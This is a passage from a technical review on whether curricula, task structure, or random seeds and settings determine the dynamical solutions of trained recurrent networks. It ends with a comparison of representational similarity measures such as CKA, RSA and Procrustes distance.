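A larger gap, for the question of training history, is that none of these networks had a curriculum. In the notation used for path dependence, the study shows that *F*(θ₀) has much the same fixed points across 30 random choices of θ₀. Earlier training affects the final phase only through the weights it leaves behind, so a curriculum replaces θ₀ with *H*(θ₀). Those weights may already contain attractors or a limit cycle, and random sampling is very unlikely to produce such weights. Agreement among random starts is therefore compatible with a strong effect of pretraining.

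### Whether networks need to start small

An older dispute is over whether networks need a curriculum to learn language. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar. Verbs had to agree in number with their subjects, even when a relative clause separated them. The network failed when Elman presented the full mixture of sentences from the start. It sometimes got agreement right across several clauses but wrong when the subject and verb were close together.

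Elman then divided training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced a quarter of them with complex ones until none were simple. This time the network learned the grammar. It also succeeded on the full mixture if he restricted its memory at first. To do this, he wiped the feedback from earlier words after every three or four words, then lengthened this window in later phases. Elman reported that both the failure and the success recurred under several starting conditions, architectures and learning settings.

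His explanation belongs to the history view. The full grammar allows many false solutions, and a network trained on all of it from the start is likely to settle on one. A network that starts with simple sentences first learns basic distinctions, such as noun from verb and singular from plural, and this early learning constrains all later changes. In the successful network, separate directions in state space tracked number and depth of embedding, whereas the failed network had noisier states with no such clear organisation.

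Elman also gave a case in which starting small does harm. The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If training at first leaves out the case where both inputs are 1, the other three fit the simpler rule "output 1 if either input is 1". A network that has learned this rule typically fails to correct it when the missing case is added. The mice that kept licking after every long odour were in a similar position, although they had only eight days to change.

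Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to replicate the benefit of starting small and could not. They used a network and grammar similar to Elman's, but added rules about meaning (for example, only humans can walk something, and only dogs can be walked). Six versions of the grammar differed in how far these rules linked a noun to its relative clause. One version had no rules about meaning, much like Elman's grammar.

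Both groups of networks made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences. One group saw 75% complex sentences throughout. The other made five passes each at 0%, 25% and 50% complex sentences, then 11 at 75%. With 20 runs per group for each grammar, the networks that started on complex sentences did better overall (p < 0.001), and the staged networks did not do better on any grammar. The networks that started on complex sentences were also nearly perfect on sentences with up to one relative clause and did well on those with two.

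Rohde and Plaut searched widely for good training settings, and theirs differed in several ways from those of Elman's failed network. Their starting weights lay between −1 and 1, while his lay between −0.001 and 0.001. They used a learning rate of 0.004 with momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next, while he used 0.1 without momentum. They also used a different output function and error measure. Since so many settings differed at once, the main experiment doesn't show which one mattered, but it does show that a curriculum can look necessary because the settings were poorly chosen.

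Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, also dispute a theoretical reason for expecting failure. Gold's 1967 proof implies that a learner cannot acquire most interesting classes of language from correct examples alone. Rohde and Plaut reply that the proof does not apply if sentences arrive at random with stable probabilities. Their 1997 paper explains that a learner that predicts the next word can then treat a wrong prediction as a kind of negative evidence.

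Rohde and Plaut's explanation anticipates the idea of simplicity bias. They argue that recurrent networks learn simple regularities before complex ones even when both are present from the start, so a teacher does not need to impose that order.

This is good evidence against the need for a curriculum, but weaker evidence that history is irrelevant. The main comparison measured prediction error, not whether the two groups represented the grammar in the same way. The staged networks also finished with higher error, although the last 11 passes were of the same kind for both groups. Rohde and Plaut had added six of those passes so that the staged networks' error could level off. If it did, starting with easy sentences caused a lasting increase in error, which would count against the view that a curriculum changes only the speed of learning.

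### Curricula that change only the speed

Kepple, Engelken and Rajan (2022), in *Curriculum Learning as a Tool to Uncover Learning Principles in the Brain*, compared the internal activity of networks trained with different curricula and found that the trained networks looked alike. Their main aim was to test whether the speed of learning under several curricula can reveal what a system is learning from, which they thought would be most useful if trained networks otherwise looked alike.

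The tasks imitate an experiment in which a mouse runs down a corridor and turns towards the side on which it has seen more cues. Each network had 350 units with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and received short pulses on a left and a right channel. In the evidence-accumulation task, pulses arrived for 2.4 seconds and the decision followed immediately. In the delayed-decision task, they arrived for half a second, and the network had to wait another half second before answering. The relevant quantity in both tasks is the discrepancy, *D*(*t*), the number of left pulses so far minus the number of right pulses.

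Half the networks used a target-based learning principle, with a loss that depended only on the output *z*. The others used a representational principle, with the loss

$$L = \sum_t \left[z(t) - z_{\text{target}}(t)\right]^2 + \lambda(t)\left[\hat{D}(t) - D(t)\right]^2$$

Here *D̂* is an extra readout of the network's activity, and λ is 0.01 while pulses are arriving and 0 afterwards. The second term pushes the network to represent the current discrepancy throughout the evidence period, in addition to answering correctly at the end.

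Kepple and colleagues designed three curricula, each of which made one feature of the task harder in small steps:

- evidence elongation, in which the evidence period began at 0.1 seconds and grew by 0.1 seconds per stage;
- delay elongation, in which the delay grew from zero in steps of 0.1 seconds (delayed-decision task only);
- discrepancy reduction, in which the smallest final discrepancy allowed began at 15 pulses, or 5 in the delayed-decision task, and fell by one per stage.

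A network moved to the next stage once it answered 75% of a test set correctly. An answer counted as correct if the output, summed over the decision period, was within 50% of its target. For each task, all curricula ended with the same test set. Each condition had 50 networks with a limit of 500 weight updates. A comparison group trained on the full task from the start. The table gives the median number of updates needed, counting every stage.

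| Task | Curriculum | Target-based | Representational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | None | 325 (32 of 50 finished) | 200 (all finished) |
| Evidence accumulation | Evidence elongation | 190 | No significant gain |
| Evidence accumulation | Discrepancy reduction | 134 | No significant gain |
| Delayed decision | None | None finished | None finished |
| Delayed decision | Delay elongation | 154 | 150 |
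| Delayed decision | Discrepancy reduction | Did not help | 226 |
| Delayed decision | Evidence elongation | Did not help | Did not help |

The curricula affected speed, and the effect differed between the two learning principles. A simple classifier given only the completion times of 20 networks per curriculum identified the learning principle in more than 90% of samples.

The trained networks, by contrast, looked the same. In every group that learned, two principal components explained at least 90% of the variance in activity. The first component followed tanh(*D*), a version of the discrepancy that flattens at large values, with a correlation of at least 0.9. The effective dimension, defined as 1/Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*², where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the variance along component *i*, was about 1.5. A network with 80% of its variance along the first component and 15% along the second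 would have about this value. A classifier given these features could not identify the learning principle even with the full data set.

This is stronger evidence that the task selects the solution than the study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, because training history varied. However, it covers fewer histories than the table suggests. Only one curriculum taught the delayed-decision task to target-based networks, so they had no second history to compare. Under the 75% rule, training could also stop within a few hundred updates, while a network's score and solution were still changing.

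The measures of internal activity are also coarse. They would probably have detected a difference as large as the one between the shaped and unshaped odour networks, since a ring spreads activity over two dimensions and would raise the effective dimension to about 2, but they could easily miss others. Suppose one network stores the discrepancy on a line attractor, while another has just two attractors, "left" and "right", with a saddle point between them. Activity in both would move one way as left pulses accumulate and the other way as right pulses do, so the first principal component would follow tanh(*D*) in each. Stopping the pulses halfway would reveal the difference, because activity would stay where it was in the first network but drift to one of the attractors in the second.

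Kepple and colleagues do not report fixed points or a test of this kind, but they mention that their results were consistent when they replaced the representational loss with one that penalises departures from two fixed points. That loss favours a representation quite different from a graded count. If the state-space measures gave the same result for both losses, they may have been too coarse to distinguish two solutions of the sort just described.

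All three curricula changed the difficulty of one task. A network that compares the two counts correctly is right at every stage, but a shortcut that works on easy trials begins to fail a stage or two later, when the trials become slightly harder. The finding by Kepple and colleagues therefore does not rule out a lasting effect from separate component tasks, or from the short-long odour trials, where a shortcut works every time. It supports the narrower claim that gradual changes in difficulty have little lasting effect on the broad shape of a network's activity.

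### Solutions that training does not find

Networks may agree because the task permits only one solution, or because ordinary training finds only one of many. Qian and Pehlevan separate these possibilities in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*.

They began with standard training on three tasks: the flip-flop, the running total of a cued stream, and memory for an angle. For each task they trained 40 networks of 128 units, ten at each of four initialisation scales. The random starting weights had variance *g*²/*N*, where *g* is the scale and *N* is the number of units. The values of *g* ranged from 0.01, where units barely affect one another, to 1.5, where an untrained network is chaotic.

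On the running-total task, every one of these networks learned the familiar solution with a line attractor for each context, whatever its initialisation scale or random seed. A linear transformation of one network's activity predicted another's almost perfectly. A measure of how activity evolves over time partly grouped the networks by initialisation scale, but the differences were small.

To look for other solutions, Qian and Pehlevan trained a new network with a penalty for resembling a standard one:

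$$L' = L + \lambda\,S(R_2^{\perp}, R_1^{\perp})$$

*L* is the ordinary task loss, *R*₁ is the activity of the standard network and *R*₂ is that of the new one. *S* measures how well a linear transformation of *R*₂ reproduces *R*₁, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ⊥ means the comparison leaves out the activity that drives the output, because two networks giving the same answers must share it. A third network then had to differ from both earlier ones.

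On the running-total task, the penalised networks' activity instead oscillated, and the context showed in the shape of the trajectory more than in its location. Their fixed points were unstable, and activity did not rest on them to store the total. In the angle task, standard networks held the angle at a fixed position on a ring of attractors, while the first penalised network kept it in a rotating pattern.

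These alternatives would matter less if they performed badly, but their performance was mixed. Standard networks usually did better under their training conditions, and the penalised flip-flop networks produced slightly imperfect outputs. But the second penalised network did moderately better than the standard ones on the running-total task when noise was high. In the angle task, the first penalised network was significantly better when both noise and memory demands were high, and significantly worse when memory demands were low. The second seems to have learned the angle task less well.

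The strong version of the task view, that the task permits only one solution, is therefore wrong for these tasks. A network can keep a running total with a line attractor, but a network of the same size and type can also do it with oscillations. The weaker claim that the task and ordinary gradient training together select the solution is still substantial, since all 40 networks reached the same one. But it makes the outcome depend on a property of the training method that animals may not share. Qian and Pehlevan point to recordings in which memory activity changes continuously over time, and to work by Pagan and colleagues in which a large population of trained networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with neural data.

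The weaker claim also leaves room for training history to matter. If the training method determines which of several possible solutions a network reaches, a curriculum might change the outcome by starting the final phase near a different solution. The penalised networks do not yet show this, because the penalty stayed in the loss throughout and so changed their final objective. The obvious test is to remove the penalty from a trained oscillating network and continue training with the ordinary loss. If the network moved to line attractors, that would lend considerable support to the task view. If it went on oscillating at equal performance, earlier training would have kept it in a solution that none of the 40 standard networks reached. Qian and Pehlevan do not report such a run.

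They acknowledge a limit on how far their results extend. All three of their tasks have standard solutions based on attractors, and they note that networks trained on timing tasks already reach more varied solutions without a penalty. Bowler and colleagues' odour task is a timing task, so the results from it and the agreement among these 40 networks may both be typical of the kind of task each group chose.

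## The case that chance and network settings matter more than history

Networks trained on timing tasks often reach different solutions even when they share a training history. According to a third view, which starts from this fact, many tasks permit several solutions, and chance and network settings determine which one a network reaches. Chance enters through the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, the order of trials and any noise. Settings include the size of the network, the scale of its starting weights and any penalties in the loss. If this view is right, a shaped and an unshaped network may differ no more than two unshaped ones do.

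### Different solutions from the same training

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, began with a network of only two units, which follows

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}} = -\mathbf{x} + W\tanh(\mathbf{x})$$

Activity starts at the point (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. The loss measures the distance from the target at that moment only. Training from 10,000 random choices of the four weights in *W* produced several kinds of dynamics. In some networks, activity settled at a fixed point near the target. In others, it joined a limit cycle that passes near the target, or passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

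A linear version with two time steps helps to explain the variety. Activity after two steps is *W*²**x**(0), so the target constrains *W*² rather than *W* directly. If *W* solves the task, −*W* does too, but it sends activity to the opposite point after the first step. A suitable *W*² can have two or four real square roots, which lie on separate branches, and the branch that gradient descent reaches depends on the initial weights. If the weights acted only once, all the solutions would form a single connected plane. Some of the variety therefore comes from applying the same weights repeatedly.

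Turner and colleagues trained 400 plain networks on each of three larger tasks, stopping when the mean squared error reached 10⁻⁴. For each task, the networks differed only in size (20, 30, 40 or 50 units) and random seed.

| Task | What the network has to do | Most common types of solution | Share of the 400 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | Respond as long after the second pulse as the second came after the first | 4 | 93% |
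| Interval discrimination | Indicate which of two intervals was longer | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | Indicate which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger | 8 | 69% |

Two networks trained on interval reproduction gave the same output on the trained intervals but timed them differently. One network timed both intervals with the same path through state space. The first pulse started activity along the path, and the second moved it back to an earlier point, from which it continued to the response. If the second pulse came too late, the network responded without it. The other network timed the second interval in a different region of state space from the first. Its activity during the first interval followed a nearly circular path, and a long delay before the second pulse showed that this path was a limit cycle.

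Networks trained on delayed discrimination differed in a similar way. One stored the size of the first pulse at a point where activity hardly changes, while another stored it in limit cycles, even though the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle.

Turner and colleagues sorted the networks into types using a program that reduces each one to a small graph. The program runs the network for much longer than a normal trial, delivers pulses at moments the task allows, and follows the activity until it slows down or repeats. It merges two paths when the gap between them is small compared with the speed of the activity. It then prunes the result to a few nodes, each representing a region of state space with one output and the same possible past and future. Each arrow between nodes represents either an input or the network's undisturbed dynamics. Networks with the same graph count as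 the same type.

An experimenter cannot run a brain this way, so it matters whether the type can be identified from activity on ordinary trials. Turner and colleagues measured features such as a trajectory's curvature, its final speed and the angle between the paths for the two intervals. They trained a classifier on these features in 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest. It did better than chance but was only partly successful. In interval reproduction, it confused two of the four main types, which behave alike during the trained intervals and differ only after the response.

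That confusion suggests the count of types is somewhat too high. Anyone who defines a solution as the computation performed on the trained task would merge those two. The contrasts between one shared path and two separate ones, and between slow points and limit cycles, would remain because both are visible on ordinary trials.

Turner and colleagues also trained networks on the cued running total, and all of them formed an approximate line attractor, as in the study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. These networks differed only in degree, such as in the size of their errors on unusual inputs. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the tasks in the earlier study gave uniform results because they require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own three tasks require one only at the end of the trial. This is plausible, since a network whose output is unconstrained until the end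 of the trial can compute the same answer in more ways.

In the running-total networks, long training reduced the error in steps, and the variation between networks on unusual inputs shrank as the error fell. This is evidence against the chance view, because some of the variation between seeds may come from stopping training early. However, considerable variation remained even in networks with very low error.

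### Settings that widen or narrow the spread

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) call it "solution degeneracy" when networks perform a task equally well but solve it differently. To find out what controls it, they trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, sine-wave generation, delayed discrimination, and path integration, in which the network tracks a position from speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks with different starting weights. Training stopped soon after a network reached the error threshold set for its task, so the networks within a condition performed similarly. On every task, their average final loss was below 2% of its starting value.

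Huang and colleagues measured the spread at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state and averaged the distance between the rules over all pairs of networks. For weights, they used

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \lVert W_1 - P^{\mathsf{T}} W_2 P \rVert$$

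where *P* renumbers the units.

To check the measure of dynamics, the researchers split each network's activity in two and measured the distance between the halves. These distances averaged about a tenth of those between networks, so most of the spread between networks was real. The settings affected this spread.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
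| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row gives some support to the view that the task determines the solution. Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex by adding input and output channels. In delayed discrimination, they also lengthened the delay or added a second output, so that networks reported how much the two pulses differed as well as which was larger. The second output produced extra line attractors and made the networks' dynamics more alike. A demanding task rules out more solutions, so chance should matter most for simple tasks, and many laboratory tasks are simple.

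Huang and colleagues suggest that adding a sub-task while shaping animals could narrow the range of strategies in the same way. Their experiment does not test this, because the second output stayed in the loss until training ended, which changed the networks' final task rather than their history.

The effect of network size depends on whether the strength of feature learning is held constant, because wider networks tend to change their internal features less during training, which by itself can make their dynamics less alike. With this control, networks became more alike as they grew from 64 to 256 units. In a finer test on the flip-flop task, the trend held from 32 to 512 units.

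An average distance cannot show whether networks fall into separate types or vary smoothly around one solution. Turner and colleagues address that question with graphs, but their networks are smaller and most of their tasks are different. Both studies include delayed discrimination, and in both, seeds alone produce real differences in dynamics on that task.

### Rich and lazy learning

Feature learning is a change in a network's internal signals, as opposed to a change in how the readout combines them. Theorists call learning "rich" when training changes these signals a lot and "lazy" when it barely changes them. The scale of the initial weights helps determine which kind occurs.

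A network with two weights shows how the size of the initial weights can determine how much a feature changes during learning. Let the output be *y* = *abx*, where *b* turns the input *x* into an internal feature and *a* reads that feature out. The input is 1, the target is 1, and *a* starts at zero. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so gradient descent in small steps keeps *b*² − *a*² constant. If *b* starts at 10, *a* only has to rise to about 0.1 for the network to learn the task, and *b* barely changes, ending at 10.0005. If *b* starts at 0.1, both weights have to grow to about 1, so the feature becomes ten times as strong.

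In a larger network, large random initial weights provide many random features, which differ from seed to seed. A lazy network solves the task using these existing features, so its solution depends on the seed. Rich networks should resemble one another more, because each must learn features that suit the task.

Huang and colleagues tested this by dividing the output by a factor γ instead of changing the starting weights. When γ is large, a given internal change has less effect on the output, so training has to change the internal activity more. As γ rose, the weights moved further from their starting values and the dynamics of the 50 networks became more alike. However, errors on longer trials became larger and more variable, possibly because the networks had fitted the training trials too closely. Networks can therefore have similar dynamics on trained trials and still differ on new ones.

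Starting weights explain only part of a trained network's dynamics. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, a study of timing and decision networks, attributes their dynamics to the interaction of task structure, initial connectivity and learning regime.

### Memory under different costs

Penalties in the loss can change the kind of solution as well as the spread. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied a memory task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size *z* and has to output *z* after a delay τ:

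$$\dot{\mathbf{x}} = -\mathbf{x} + W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}\,u(t), \qquad y = \mathbf{c}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

The task requires only that **c**ᵀ*e*<sup>(*W*−*I*)τ</sup>**b** = 1, a condition that very many networks meet. Qian and Pehlevan chose among them by minimising a combined cost,

$$E_x + \lambda\left(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2\right)$$

where *E<sub>x</sub>* is the squared activity added up over time for a pulse of size 1. The weighting λ determines how much large weights cost relative to high activity.

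When λ is large, the best network has *W* = α**cc**ᵀ. For delays of at least one time constant, α is close to 1, which almost cancels the leak along a single direction, **c**, from which the output is read. The network keeps the memory as steady activity along **c**. Gradient descent from small starting weights reaches a similar solution, so ordinary training already favours small weights.

Steady activity incurs a high penalty when λ is small. A network can reduce the penalty by passing the signal along a chain of directions in state space and amplifying it at each step, so that activity stays faint for most of the delay and peaks at the readout. With *N* units, the activity penalty cannot fall below τ/*N*, and a chain can come within a factor of about π of this limit. Doubling the length of the chain therefore roughly halves the activity needed, but the chain requires large weights.

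It also makes the network fragile. Let **q**(*t*) be the sensitivity of the final output to a small disturbance at time *t*. In a linear network with a pulse of size 1, **q**(*t*)·**x**(*t*) equals 1 throughout the delay, because the activity at any moment already determines the final output. Adding this up over the delay gives τ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$$

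where *E<sub>q</sub>* is the squared sensitivity added up over time. If a network reaches this limit, halving its activity cost doubles its sensitivity to noise.

Nonlinear networks showed the same trade-off. When training mainly penalized large weights, the networks stored each of two stimuli at its own stable fixed point. Below a critical value of λ, these fixed points disappeared, and the networks relied on a precisely timed burst of activity instead. The stimuli and correct answers were the same throughout, and there was no curriculum.

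A defender of the task view could reply that these networks had different tasks, because a penalty is part of the objective. That is a reasonable way to describe an artificial network, but it is less helpful for a brain, where the experimenter sets the task without knowing the penalties. Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to reproduce a one-dimensional summary of recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, an area involved in preparing movements. An intermediate weighting, combined with noise during training, best matched the recordings. If the mouse brain operates under such penalties, networks trained in the standard way may reach the wrong solution whatever their curriculum.

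### One loss, two ways to switch rhythm

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks of 100 units with the same loss and settings, varying only the random seed. Each network learned to switch between four rhythms when a brief pulse indicated which one to produce. From slowest to fastest, the rhythms were theta, alpha, beta and gamma, spanning 4 to 50 Hz. The output was the average activity of all the units, and the loss depended only on how much of its power fell in the correct band. Eighteen runs reached the target loss of 10⁻⁶, and the other two came close.

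The switch from alpha to beta took two forms. In 7 runs, the units largely stopped oscillating in the alpha band. In the other 13, they continued but out of step, so their alpha oscillations cancelled in the average. In one such network, 98 of the 100 units kept at least half of their alpha amplitude after the switch, and alpha amplitude roughly doubled on average across all units, but almost no alpha rhythm remained in the output.

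Other features hardly varied. In most runs, the units most active in the theta rhythm formed a largely separate group. In the typical network, the two highest-frequency rhythms, beta and gamma, depended on fast units. Holding the fastest 10% of units at their average activity reduced the median power of both rhythms to zero. The same loss therefore determined some parts of the solution but not others.

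The loss did not constrain individual units, so networks could use either suppression or cancellation. Yamaguti and Nakamura attribute the choice to training initialisation, but each seed also affected the random sequence of rhythms and the noise during training, and their experiment does not separate these influences. Turner and colleagues isolate the effect of initialisation more cleanly with a two-unit network that had one fixed starting state, one target and no noise, so that only its starting weights varied.

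### The spread between seeds as a yardstick

With this much variation between seeds, a difference between two histories counts only if it exceeds the spread between seeds under one history. Suppose *d* measures how far apart two solutions are. For histories A and B, the effect of history is then

$$\Delta = \bar{d}_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{d}_{AA} + \bar{d}_{BB}\right)$$

The first term is the average distance between networks with different histories, and the others are average distances between networks with the same history. If Δ is close to zero, changing the history separates networks about as much as changing the seed alone. Repeatedly shuffling the labels A and B among the networks and recalculating Δ shows how large Δ would be by chance.

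When solutions fall into types, the comparison is between proportions, and 20 networks per group can be too few. In the rhythm-switching result, 13 of 20 networks used cancellation. If a curriculum reversed that majority, so that only 7 of 20 did, Fisher's exact test would give a *p*-value of about 0.11, which is weak evidence that the curriculum had an effect.

Giving each pair of networks the same starting weights makes the comparison more sensitive and can reveal an effect that doesn't show in the proportions. A curriculum might move one seed from suppression to cancellation and another the opposite way, which would leave the proportions unchanged even though history affected both networks. To detect this, a researcher would also have to repeat each history from the same starting weights with a new order of trials.

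The difference between the fully shaped and unshaped odour-timing networks of Bowler and colleagues seems to meet this standard, though the two groups also differed in performance. Of the networks shaped only on long-short trials, some formed the ring and others did not, so training one network per curriculum could have led to the conclusion that this shaping produces the ring or that it doesn't.

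However, none of the experiments on seeds and settings varied the curriculum. They show that chance and settings can matter a great deal, but not whether these matter more than history. A direct comparison would train networks from many seeds under several histories and settings, and measure how much of the variation in solutions each factor explains.

The evidence for chance can also be read as partly supporting the history view, because early training sets the starting weights for the final phase. Turner and colleagues conclude that solutions are isolated from one another in weight space, so that initial conditions "largely determine the outcome". If random differences in starting weights can lead networks to different solutions, the more systematic differences left by pretraining should be able to do so too.

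The reply works only if pretraining brings networks with different seeds to the same region of weight space, or at least makes one type of solution much more common. Otherwise, the spread between seeds persists and the curriculum has not selected a solution. The final phase must also leave that early structure largely in place, which is less likely when learning is rich. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the networks that moved furthest from their starting weights had the most similar dynamics.

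## How to tell whether two networks have the same solution

As Huang, Singh and colleagues made their tasks more complex, the trained networks became more alike in their dynamics and less alike in their weights. Whether those networks converged on one solution depends on whether a researcher compares dynamics or weights. Part of the dispute over training history also arises because researchers compare different properties. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that geometry varied across networks whose fixed points agreed, so either side can cite their result, depending on how it defines "same".

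Researchers compare networks by their weights, the geometry of their activity, their dynamics, or their behaviour on inputs they were not trained on. Two networks that match in one of these ways can still differ in another.

### Weights

Two networks with identical weights have identical solutions, but different weights prove very little. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for a two-layer linear network, whose output is *W*₂*W*₁**x**. For any invertible matrix *Q*, the change

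$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}$$

leaves every output as it was, because *Q*⁻¹ cancels *Q*. The hidden activity does change, from *W*₁**x** to *QW*₁**x**, so the geometry changes along with the weights. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden patterns for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, without any effect on the answers. The reverse is also possible, since a new readout *W*₂ gives the network a different function while its hidden activity stays the same.

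A general *Q* no longer cancels once a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so this exact exchange does not work in the recurrent networks used in neuroscience. But Braun and colleagues found the same separation of function and representation in simulations of nonlinear networks.

Requiring robustness to noise in the weights removed the freedom in the networks' geometry, because it forces a network to arrange its inputs in a way that the task determines. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs or low error on new examples did not remove it. A difference in geometry therefore means more if both networks had to work with noisy weights.

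### The geometry of activity

Geometric comparisons measure how a network arranges a set of stimuli in state space, without regard to individual units. A representational dissimilarity matrix lists the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli. Its size depends on the number of stimuli, not the number of units, so a researcher can compare a network of 64 units with a recording of 200 neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this by correlating the entries of the two matrices.

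Suppose four stimuli cover every combination of two features, each coded as plus or minus 1. Network A has one unit per feature and encodes both equally. Network B encodes the second feature at half strength, and network C does not encode it. Two stimuli that differ only in the second feature are 2 apart in A, 1 apart in B and 0 apart in C.

CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, starts from the activity itself. Let *X* hold one network's activity, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Let *Y* hold the other network's activity for the same stimuli. Linear CKA is

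$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf{T}}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf{T}}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf{T}}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A, *X*ᵀ*X* has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives √32. For B, *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 4 and 1, which gives √17, and *Y*ᵀ*X* has 4 and 2, whose squares add up to 20. The score for A and B is 20/(√32 × √17), or about 0.86. For A and C it is 16/(√32 × 4), or about 0.71. Network C has lost a feature completely, and its score is still high.

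Procrustes distance comes from rotating or reflecting one set of patterns until it fits the other as closely as possible. In its angular form it is

$$\theta(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\arccos\frac{\langle X, YQ\rangle}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

where *Q* ranges over rotations and reflections, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. An angle of 0° means a perfect fit.

| Pair | CKA | RSA correlation | Procrustes angle |
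|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 18° |
| A and C | 0.71 | 0.50 | 45° |
| B and C | 0.97 | 0.98 | 27° |

CKA and RSA both place B closer to C, which lacks the second feature, than to A, which has it. Procrustes distance places B closer to A, which is the better answer for most purposes because a readout can double the weight on B's weak second feature but cannot recover that feature from C.

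The disagreement arises because CKA weights each direction by its variance, and halving a feature's strength cuts its variance to a quarter. Kornblith and colleagues regard this weighting as an advantage because networks trained from different starting weights tend to share their large principal components. A score that ignores scale also gives the same result for any two full-rank representations once a network has at least as many units as there are stimuli. However, a small component, which CKA gives little weight, may carry something the task needs.

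Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested similarity measures on monkey recordings in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started with random data and adjusted it until its similarity to a recording was close to the maximum. For recordings from a task that required attention to either colour or motion, the artificial data could reach a CKA near 1 while a decoder still read the context (which feature to attend to) less accurately from it than from the neurons. On the recordings of Mante and colleagues, the score at which the artificial data carried most of the context information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, so no general threshold can define a "good" score. The measures also produced different rankings of a set of trained recurrent networks by their similarity to the recordings.

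Networks that solve a task in the same way can also have low similarity scores. Suppose network D encodes both features exactly as A does, and a third unit signals at triple strength whether the two features match. If the task never uses that signal, D can solve it in the same way as A, but their CKA is only 0.16. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan point out that such irrelevant activity can push both CKA and RSA arbitrarily close to 0. They therefore penalised the new network for how well its activity predicted the old one's, because extra activity cannot reduce that measure.

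### Recent criticism of geometric scores

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, deliberately changed the internal organisation of networks to test whether similarity scores would change too. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, 20 with the ordinary loss and 20 with an extra term that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Mean CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 for both groups, and neither RSA nor a Procrustes score differed significantly. Yet the specialised networks relied on more digit-specific pathways and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28%, against 32% for the ordinary networks).

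The gap on blurred images is small, and these were feedforward networks with different final objectives. Someone who defines a solution by the information available to a readout could also argue that the two groups have the same solution. The experiment still shows that networks with equal scores can distribute the work differently across their units.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives functional similarity from representational similarity, which seems to support that reply, but the derivation requires a strong sense of "representational" in which the activity preserves everything about the input. Two networks that keep only what one task needs may discard different information and diverge on another task. The guarantee also concerns what a readout could extract, while Braun and colleagues study what a network's own readout does, so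 the two results are compatible.

Another criticism is that unrelated networks can have a raw CKA well above 0. In two wide random networks, all the stimuli tend to lie about equally far apart, so the networks have similar dissimilarity matrices. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes repeatedly shuffling which stimulus in one network is paired with which in the other, recalculating the score each time, and counting only similarity above a high percentile of the shuffled scores. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that this correction can itself reverse a trend when applied to the best match among many pairs of layers. Most networks in the debate over training history have a single recurrent layer, so the shuffled baseline is fairly safe for them.

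### Dynamics

Geometric scores compare the states that a network's activity visits, but not the rule that moves it from one state to the next. Comparing fixed points is meant to capture that rule. For the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues ordered each network's fixed points by the output they produce, so that the same memory had the same position in every network, and then measured the distance between the networks' tables of transition probabilities.

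This comparison detects a missing attractor or a changed route between two memories, and it is unaffected by stretching or bending of state space. It does not capture what happens away from the fixed points, which is a serious gap for timing tasks, where the answer depends on activity that is still changing. Turner and colleagues built their graphs from whole trajectories for this reason. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) adds that comparisons based on where activity settles are only qualitative.

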